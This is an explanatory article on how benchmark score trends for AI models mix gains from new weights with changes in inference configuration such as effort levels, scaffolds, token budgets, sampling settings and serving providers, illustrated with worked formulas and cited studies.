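# Separating model improvement from inference configuration in AI progress trends

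## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release an AI model, and independent testers publish their own. Forecasters compare these scores over time to judge how fast AI is improving and how capable it will be in a year or two. Most of the models are large language models, which take in text and continue it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

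Training a model produces its weights, a long list of numbers that stay the same however anyone runs the model. The configuration is everything else about how testers run the model, including how much text it may produce before it answers, which tools it can use, the method for picking each next token, and whose computers it runs on. A benchmark score depends on both the weights and the configuration, and both have changed a great deal over the years that the trend lines cover.

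### One question through a model

A coding task shows most of the places where something can vary. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition, has 132 tasks set in real open-source software projects. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) includes it in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Suppose that one of the tasks is to repair a function that crashes on empty files. (The example is made up, since Cognition keeps the real tasks secret.)

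The task first goes to a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Many papers call it a harness. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task description, general instructions and a list of available tools. Artificial Analysis uses its own scaffold, Stirrup, for this benchmark. The scaffold is part of the configuration because another tester could run the same model on the same 132 tasks with different instructions and tools and get a different score.

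Now the weights come in. The model converts the prompt into tokens and computes a raw score z for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The weights and the text so far determine the z values. The tester or the provider picks T, the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with raw scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the first a probability of 73%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives it 88%. With top-p, another common parameter, the software draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p. Parameters like these are called sampling settings, and they are also part of the configuration. Because the draw is random, the same model with the same settings can repair the function on one run and fail on the next.

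Current models usually generate reasoning before they answer, often thousands of tokens of it, in which they try out approaches and check them. The length of this reasoning depends partly on the model's weights and partly on two settings outside them, the token budget and the effort level. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one task, including those it reads, writes and uses for reasoning. Several developers now offer effort levels, with names such as low, high and max. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude models receive the effort level as input along with the prompt, and have learned in training how to behave at each level. In the guide's illustration, one prompt leads to about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level.

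An effort setting is part of the configuration, since a tester can change it without changing the model's weights, but the model's response to it depends on those weights. An older model that never learned to use an effort setting gains nothing from having one. This matters when dividing a gain between model improvement and configuration.

To repair the function, the model needs to read the code. It generates a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies a command, such as opening a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back to the model, which generates the next call. The loop continues until the model signals that it is finished or the budget runs out. Performance also depends on what the model can reach through its tools. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a paper on how to report the results of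 AI agents, splits performance into model, scaffold and "world", meaning roughly the workspace and the knowledge within the agent's reach. The paper applied that split to public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems and found that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

The last large part of the configuration is the serving stack, which consists of the provider, the interface, the inference engine (the program that runs the weights), the numerical precision and the hardware. Providers can change it without changing the model's name. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model for general use, has an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos share the same underlying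 model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Finally, the benchmark grades each attempt by running tests on the repaired code and having a second language model judge it against a rubric. The rubric and tests assess whether the project's maintainers would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. The tasks and grading rule are part of the benchmark, not the model's weights or configuration, but changing either will also change scores. Artificial Analysis runs each FrontierCode task three times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which makes 396 attempts per model. The published percentage is the average score across those attempts.

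### From scores to trends

Forecasters usually take a benchmark, find the best score that any model had reached by each date, plot those records against the models' release dates, fit a line, and extend it into the future.

Percentages make this awkward because they stop at 100. Take an invented benchmark on which the best model scored 20% in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. A straight line through the two points predicts 80% for January 2027 and 110% for January 2028. Forecasters therefore often convert the scores to logits first. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is

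logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

that is, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It stretches the scale near 0% and near 100%. Going from 94% to 95% looks like a trifle next to going from 50% to 54.6%, but in logits the first step is 0.19 and the second 0.18. The reason is easier to see in the failures: a model that moves from 94% to 95% has got rid of a sixth of its remaining errors.

On the invented benchmark, the record goes from a logit of −1.39 to 0 in a year. Another 1.39 takes it to 80% in January 2027, as before, but the next step leads to 94%, and the line never crosses 100%. With more than two records the forecaster fits

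logit(score) = a + b × date

choosing a and b so that the line passes as near as possible to all the points. The slope b is the estimated pace of progress, and the forecast assumes that it will hold.

The logit can't correct for an arbitrary choice of tasks. For example, CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but the Intelligence Index uses only 40 of them. Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five of their attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset. Both scores are correct, but a ten-point gain can mean different things on different benchmarks.

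One response is to use a unit from outside the test. The time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR made popular, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, testers give the model many tasks for which they know the human times, and fit a curve of the form

logit(p) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. A model that completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour. Forecasters plot the logarithm of h against release date, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

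Another response is to pool many benchmarks into a capability scale that gives each model one number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this for comparisons over time, and Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index with the same purpose in October 2026. Pooled scales and time horizons both give forecasters a better measure of capability to plot over time, but both still depend on the inference configuration used in testing, including the scaffold and token budget.

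Record scores in particular are likely to depend heavily on inference configuration. A record is the highest score anyone has obtained, and developers and testers who want to show what a model can do tend to pick generous settings. What counts as generous changes every year as budgets grow and scaffolds improve.

### A model and a setting

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November 2026 with 65 points. The full label in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* adds "Max, Default Fallback" to the model's name, and both terms describe configuration.

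The "max" effort setting is expensive. An average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. Over the whole index, the model generated 275 million tokens, against a median of 73 million for comparable models. It also took in 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred for each token it generated, presumably because the scaffold keeps resending the growing transcript.

Few people work this way. The French technology news site LeMagIT judged the model worthwhile only at high effort and less effective at medium and low (*Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic itself recommends a smaller model, Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort for most tasks.

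A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its effort setting. On the version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at max effort and 35 at low effort with the same weights, at costs of $10.04 and $0.98 per task. That 23-point difference is more than three times the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 when both run at max. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in the family, running at max, so which of the two ranks higher depends on their settings.

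The difference in scores between effort settings also depends on the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points from low to max effort on the previous version of the index and 20 on the new one. A correction for effort based on one set of benchmarks may therefore not apply to another.

"Default Fallback" means that when Fable's safeguards flag a request, Anthropic's servers can pass it to a different model, so a small part of a score can come from a model other than the one named. During tests of the predecessor, Fable 5.1, other models produced about 4% of the output tokens, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. With Fable 5, the model before that, the fallback was used on roughly 8% of the index's tasks. Testers who did not want the fallback could count a flagged request as a failure instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators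 choosing between a "pure" test of the model and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks.

A forecaster also has to check which version of the test produced a score. Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on the index as it stood on September 1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists the same model at 53 on version 4.3, again at max effort and with the fallback. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the leader in January was GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting, with 51 on version 4.0. Because the tests changed, a plot of the headline scores, which were 51 in January, 66 in September and 65 in November, could misleadingly suggest that progress had stopped in the autumn.

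A configuration that drifts while the benchmark stays the same is much harder to notice than a change of benchmark version, which testers number. In the invented benchmark from earlier, the record rose from 20% to 50% in a year. Suppose the newer model had a larger token budget and a better scaffold, and would have scored 35% with the older model's budget and scaffold. The model itself would then account for 0.77 of the 1.39 logits gained. A forecaster who expects both kinds of improvement to continue predicts 80% for the following January. One who expects budgets and scaffolds to stay where they are, and the models to keep gaining 0.77 logits a year, predicts 68%.

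Which of these forecasts is better depends on the question. Someone asking when AI systems will be able to do a certain job, by whatever means, has good reason to count better scaffolds and larger budgets as progress. For someone asking how fast training is producing better models, these changes obscure the answer. Both need to know how much of a rise in score between two dates would have remained if testers had run the newer model in the old way, and the published trend does not show this.

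## Splitting a gain between the model and its configuration

A trend line compares an old model in an old configuration with a new model in a new one. To divide the gain between model and configuration, a tester also needs scores for the new model in the old configuration and the old model in the new one. Here is an invented example with all four scores.

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
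|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 52% | 70% |

The trend line rises by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. In the old configuration, the new model is worth 12 points. In the new configuration it is worth 22. The new configuration adds 8 points to the old model's score and 18 to the new model's. If the two improvements simply added up, the new model in the new configuration would score 40 + 12 + 8 = 60%. The other 10 points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when the new model meets the new configuration:

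interaction = 70 − 52 − 48 + 40 = 10

Because of these 10 points, the split depends on the order of the changes, much as a price index depends on whether it uses a base-period or a current-period basket. Changing the model first gives 12 points to the model and 18 to the configuration, while changing the configuration first gives them 22 and 8. A common compromise is to average the two orders, which gives 17 and 13. The averages always add up to the whole gain, but they simply divide the interaction equally between the model and the configuration.

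The interaction remains when the scores are converted from percentages to logits. The four scores become −0.41 and −0.08 for the old model and 0.08 and 0.85 for the new one. Changing the model adds 0.49 or 0.93, depending on the configuration, and changing the configuration adds 0.33 or 0.77, depending on the model, so the interaction is 0.44. The averages are 0.71 for the model and 0.55 for the configuration, almost the same proportions as with percentages.

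Measuring gains in logits removes some interactions. Suppose the old system scores 80%, and either improvement alone raises it to 90%. Both together should reach 100% if the gains add in percentage points, but 95.3% if they add in logits. A system with both improvements that scores 95.3% therefore falls almost 5 points short on the percentage scale but shows no interaction on the logit scale, so anyone claiming an interaction needs to state the scale.

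Real interactions can be much larger than the one in the invented example. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for several Claude models in two scaffolds, its own CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. The leaderboard team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that with CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page shows that with Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Each change alone loses 9 points, but the two together gain 27, so the interaction is 45 points. Averaging the orders credits the model and the scaffold with 13.5 points each, although neither change produces a 13.5-point gain in either order.

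The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The interaction was much weaker for the smaller Sonnet models. Sonnet 4 scored 33% and 47% in the two scaffolds, a gap of 14 points, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% and 62%, a gap of 18 points, so the interaction was only 4 points.

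With more than two models and scaffolds, the usual tool is analysis of variance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) applies it to medical tasks in a balanced design, in which every model runs in every scaffold equally often. It divides the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and rerun noise, and counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share. On the invented table, without rerun noise, the scaffold's share would be 40% with the interaction included and 35% without it. Either definition is defensible, but a reader comparing scaffold shares across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

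### When configuration bends a trend

A trend line runs through many models, and the configuration may change a little with each. Suppose that better models raise the score by m logits a year, and that the score also depends on one setting c, such as the number of times testers have doubled the token budget:

logit(score) = a + m × date + g × c + noise

Here g is the effect of the setting on the score. If the setting drifts upward by d a year on average, a forecaster who fits a line to date alone will find a slope of about

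b = m + g × d

The distortion is g × d, where g is the setting's effect on the score and d is the setting's drift over time. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a hypothetical example, if each doubling of the token budget adds 0.2 logits and testers double the budget twice a year, the budget contributes 0.4 logits a year. If the fitted slope is 1.0 logits a year, the models account for the other 0.6.

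A setting distorts the trend only if it affects scores and tends to change in one direction over the years. If testers choose different temperatures with no such tendency, the points scatter and the slope becomes less certain, but it doesn't get steeper on average. A scaffold that developers improve every few months does make it steeper. A setting that nobody changes neither scatters the points nor steepens the slope, even if its effect on scores is enormous. The distortion can also be negative. If testers respond to rising costs by moving to cheaper settings, the trend understates how fast the models are improving. With several settings, the distortions add up.

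The rule is more complicated when the model and its configuration interact, because g then differs between models. If newer models make better use of a large budget, and budgets are also growing, the two effects multiply. A plot of scores can then curve upward even though the models improve steadily at the old budget.

A forecaster who knows the setting for every score can include it in the regression, as the studies that control for cost do. This works only if the setting varies among models of about the same age. If the setting changes in step with the release date, the two variables are collinear, so the data determine only the sum m + g × d, and any division of that sum fits equally well.

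### Why the cells stay empty

Public benchmark data are often close to this bad case, because developers release new models together with new scaffolds and few people pay to run an old model in a new scaffold. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) found 166 usable public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. These runs covered 111 models and 65 scaffolds, but 93 of the models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the scaffolds were used with only one model.

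When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data give their combined effect but not each one's share. The statistical method still divides that effect, according to its starting assumptions. Across all the runs, Bulut attributed 53% of the variation in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to particular pairs. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross, the figures were 81%, 14% and 5%, with wide uncertainty (the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with many more crossed runs, they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

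Scaffolds seem to account for little of the spread among models in these results, but they could still distort a trend if they change steadily over time. The results describe the spread among all the models together, old and new, strong and weak, so they don't isolate change over time.

The pair effects are also larger than 4% or 5% suggests. Bulut estimated their standard deviation at 0.54 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench. An interaction calculated from four cells combines four pair effects, so if these are independent, its standard deviation is twice as large, about 1.1 and 0.6 logits respectively. The invented example's interaction of 0.44 would be unremarkable on either benchmark. Some of the variation in pair effects is rerun noise, and some comes from differences that the labels don't record, such as a newer version of a scaffold.

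Bulut also used the fitted statistical model to predict scores for model-scaffold pairs missing from its data. When the model and the scaffold each appeared in other pairs, the predictions missed by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking but poor for splitting a gain in which the configuration may be worth 8 points.

### A benchmark without a scaffold

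Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a test in which part of the configuration is absent. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this while studying whether AI progress has shifted toward harder tasks. It split models into those from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

Meng and colleagues found that a very simple statistical model reproduces most of the shift in METR's time-horizon data. It gives each AI model one ability θ and each task one difficulty b, and the probability of success p follows logit(p) = θ − b. As ability rises steadily, easy tasks reach their ceiling and harder ones enter the range where success changes fastest. On tasks that take a person 15 to 60 minutes, success rose by 6 percentage points a year before the divide and by 37 after it, close to the 39 that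 the simple model predicts. The observed pace was clearly above the prediction only on tasks of more than four hours, where success rose by 21 points a year and the predicted rise was 13.

The METR data can't show whether that remainder came from the models or their scaffolds, because model era and scaffold era were collinear. On the hardest tasks, restricting the comparison to a single scaffold used in both eras left only one newer model, which its developer had not trained for reasoning.

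They turned to LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. A model reads the problem and writes a program, with no tools and no scaffold. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which the contests' human organisers had sorted into 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard. The analysis had two steps. Meng and colleagues first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, and froze that number. They then fitted the results on hard problems with

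logit(p) = α × θ + c + δ × new

where c is a separate constant for each problem, "new" is 1 for models released after the divide and 0 for the others, and α is how strongly ability counts on hard problems. The quantity of interest is δ, the newer models' advantage on hard problems beyond what their easier results predict.

With α set to 1, δ was 0.40 logits, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67 from resampling problems. That raises a success rate of 18% on hard problems to about 25%. The data were not enough to determine both α and δ, so the result depends on the assumed α, but the advantage would disappear only if α were above about 1.22, and the researchers estimated it at 0.83. The dependence on one developer is a bigger weakness. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and an interval based on resampling whole model families includes zero.

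This is good evidence that scaffolds do not explain the whole shift toward hard problems. It doesn't divide the overall gain between models and configuration, since δ leaves out the general rise in ability. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because a reasoning model on LiveCodeBench still writes its long chain of thought, which Meng and colleagues count as the model's own performance. They did check the effect of repeated attempts, one form of extra computation. The older models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts, while the newer models solved 27.6% in one attempt. The study does not control for longer reasoning within an attempt.

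The experiment is hard to repeat on a new benchmark because developers have retired the leading closed models from before the divide. The researchers looked for older models in existing results from 2025 mathematics contests and found at most two per contest. If testers don't fill the mixed cells while both models are available, they may never be able to.

### Three questions about progress

Even a complete table doesn't give a single figure for progress. For someone asking what the best system can do, all 30 points in the hypothetical example count as progress, provided the task is worth the price of the new configuration.

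Comparing the two models in the same column gives the gain at a fixed budget, which is 12 or 22 points depending on the column. The newer column is usually closer to how people will use the model.

The table needs prices to show what a buyer can get for a given sum. Suppose the old configuration costs $1 per task and the new one $8. A buyer with $1 per task gains 12 points by running the new model in the old configuration. If the price of the new configuration later falls to $1, the same buyer gains another 18 points, although neither the weights nor the settings have changed. METR has proposed a similar measure, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* describes as a dollar figure for how cost-effective agents are at solving problems.

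"Fixed budget" is ambiguous when tasks are getting longer, because a week's work takes more tokens than an hour's, whether a person or a model writes them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes measuring spending as a fraction of what a person would cost on the same task. If that fraction stays constant while models complete longer tasks, spending is rising because the tasks are larger. If the fraction rises, the gain comes at least partly from spending more on the same work, which cannot continue once AI costs as much as a person.

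Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, though the charts in its post use made-up data. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this percentage has not risen as the models improved. On that evidence, a cap on tokens per task would penalise newer models for attempting bigger tasks, while a cap set as a percentage of human cost would not.

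### Training a model to use its budget

The gains of reasoning models are the hardest to divide. Developers train these models to work through problems at length, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training changes the weights, but much of its benefit appears only with a larger token budget.

Two analyses of the same data show how much the split depends on the method. Both compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the unconfirmed assumption that the newer model is essentially the older one plus reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved about half of the improvement with extended thinking switched off, so Epoch AI credited training and longer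 thinking about equally.

But the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, even with extended thinking off. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this by drawing a line through the newer model's scores at different token counts and reading off what it would have scored at the older model's token count. On a set of hard high-school mathematics problems, the newer model gained 6 points at equal length and 28 more from chains of thought up to 30 times as long, so 82% of the gain came from inference compute. The share was 63% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics contest.

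Ord's calculation fills three cells of the table but has no score for the older model with 30 times the tokens. If, as an extreme case, the older model could not have used the extra tokens at all, the larger budget alone adds nothing, the training alone adds 6 points, and the interaction is 28. Counting the budget first then gives training all 34 points. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points to training and 14 to the budget, so inference compute's share of the gain falls from 82% to 41% with the same data.

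Ord's figure still suits its purpose, which is to work out what the gains cost, because anyone who wants the 28 points has to pay for the long chains every time. But for a forecaster who wants to know what would have happened without the training, the same 28 points are due just as much to the training. It seems best to report them as an interaction between the training and the long chains, rather than divide them between the two.

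Comparisons between two reasoning models are easier, since both can use a large token budget. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares OpenAI's models at a range of token counts and finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. The improvement appears as a shift in the whole curve of score against tokens, although that shift includes the effects of every change OpenAI made between the models.

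Such shifts can reduce the budget a gain requires from huge to modest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. The share of a gain attributed to training rather than inference budget therefore also depends on when it is measured.

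### Better weights or more practice

If a tester fills all four cells and finds that the model's share is large, the gain is in the weights, but it may still be narrower than it looks. Developers can train models on material that resembles a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions, without including the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and regard it as legitimate or at least unavoidable.

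The researchers tested 56 models of up to 70 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning for chat, in a single configuration. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

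Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, the researchers compared older models with and without the extra training. The gap was about as large as the original one between newer and older models. In the second, they took two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage and rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Newer models then led by 11 to 12 points, although the questions required the same knowledge.

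The finding concerns progress at equal training computation, and newer models that were trained with more still benefited from the extra computation. Practice at a format is also a real improvement for anyone who needs that format. It becomes a problem when a forecaster assumes that a gain on MMLU means equal gains elsewhere.

Reasoning models raise the same doubt. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel then gave every model, including the original, a short round of reinforcement learning, using one solved example and then the benchmark's questions without the answers, and the average lead nearly vanished.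 Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the reasoning of a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

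## Sampling settings, serving and noise

A model's score changes when testers rerun it, and it can change more when they use a different temperature, a different provider or a machine with more memory. The tables in the last section don't account for this variation. Only changes that keep moving scores in the same direction over the years distort a trend line, and the rest scatter the points around it.

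### Temperature and top-p

At lower temperatures, the software picks the most likely token more often, and at 0 it always does, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p instead removes the unlikely tokens. If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three, which total 95%, and rescales them to 63%, 26% and 11%.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how temperature and top-p affect the scores of nine small open models on three sets of mathematics problems. They varied each setting separately from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Temperature changed a model's average score by up to 15 points and top-p by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but made scores less stable.

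The best temperature differs between models, so the choice of temperature can decide whether a new model looks better than an old one. DeepSWE-preview is a version of the open model Qwen3-32B with further training for coding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested both on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold. At the temperatures their developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9%. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored 19.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 22.3%. A tester who set every model to 0 for fairness would conclude that the extra training had done harm. Going from 0 to the recommended temperature adds 15.2 points to DeepSWE-preview but only 1.6 to Qwen3-32B, an interaction between model and temperature of 13.6 points.

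A gradual move among testers from temperature 0 to each developer's recommended setting could therefore make a trend steeper.

### Four ways to ask 198 questions

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI compared how four popular software libraries run it.

| Library | Default temperature | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0 for models reached over the internet | Asks for step-by-step thinking |
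| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Asks for step-by-step thinking and the letter on the last line; general instructions vary by model |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | Asks for the letter on the last line, after one sentence of general instructions |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | Asks for the letter only |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

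Six points may look like a lot, but 198 questions are few. If each answer is right with probability p, the standard error of a score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.77 × 0.23/198) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points for a score near 77%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 71% to 83%, which covers every score Epoch AI obtained. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a gap of 6 is only 1.4 standard errors. The gap is also the distance between the highest and lowest of several scores, which chance alone tends to make large. To bring the standard error down to 1 point, the benchmark would need about 1,800 questions.

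This formula is somewhat too pessimistic for comparing two prompts on the same questions. It includes the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark, and both prompts share that luck. If the model answers question i correctly with probability p(i), and p is the average over all questions, then

p(1 − p) = average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) + variance of p(i)

and only the first term on the right produces rerun noise. A model that always solves the same 77% of the questions has a standard error of 3 points and no rerun noise at all. Real models lie in between. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives 2.1 points for a score of 31.4%, but when Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE ten times in one configuration with that average, the standard deviation was only 1.0.

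The smaller margin of error, rerun noise, is usually the right one for a trend on one fixed benchmark, while a claim about how well models answer science questions in general needs the larger one. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI saw scores vary by about 6 points even with a single implementation, so its test neither establishes that the prompts matter nor rules out an effect of a few points.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

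Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions, so the calculation behind one user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

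The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 answers matched when the lab used software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method intended to give identical results on different types of chip as well.

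One different word can decide whether an agent solves a task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same, but one run then continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. In the "search" run, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the "check" run, it looked through a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

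Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups, covering two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. They used AIME'24, which has 30 problems from a high-school mathematics contest. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores across set-ups was 9 points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and time. Testers can also sample at a higher temperature and average many runs. In the 16-bit format, the standard deviation across set-ups was then 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 with 64.

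### How much noise matters

Most published agent scores come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

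n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs of each system, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5, that is 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

Much research on reasoning has relied on fewer runs and smaller benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had made by training a small DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. They ran each model on AIME'24 with ten random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). The original DeepSeek model scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% in the AIME'24 retest, which is not a clear improvement. Only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%, improved robustly across the benchmarks.

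A trend over several years is much less sensitive to this noise. Suppose a forecaster has ten models, released at even intervals over three years, and each score has 2 points of random noise. The fitted slope then has a standard error of about 0.7 points a year, which is small next to a benchmark gain of 20 or 30 points a year. With forty models, the standard error falls to about 0.4. But if changes in a setting steadily raise scores by a total of 6 points over the three years, they add 2 points a year to the slope, and collecting more models does not remove that bias.

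### Providers and their faults

Few testers run the largest models on their own machines. Their requests usually go through an API, and sometimes through an aggregator that forwards them to one of many providers, before reaching the inference engine, and something can go wrong at each step.

Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers to measure how the provider affects scores. It kept everything else the same, averaged four runs, and retried a failed request up to three times before counting it as a wrong answer. For the scores on its benchmarking site, it normally resolves such errors first. Scores differed between providers for every model, and Epoch AI judged the choice of provider to be the largest source of score variation among the factors involved in accessing a model.

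Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or cut-off answers before the model had reached its limit, or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete the test properly, so Epoch AI dropped the providers that allowed less. A few requests ran past the ten-minute timeout. When Epoch AI used Amazon Bedrock through the aggregator OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting didn't get through, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

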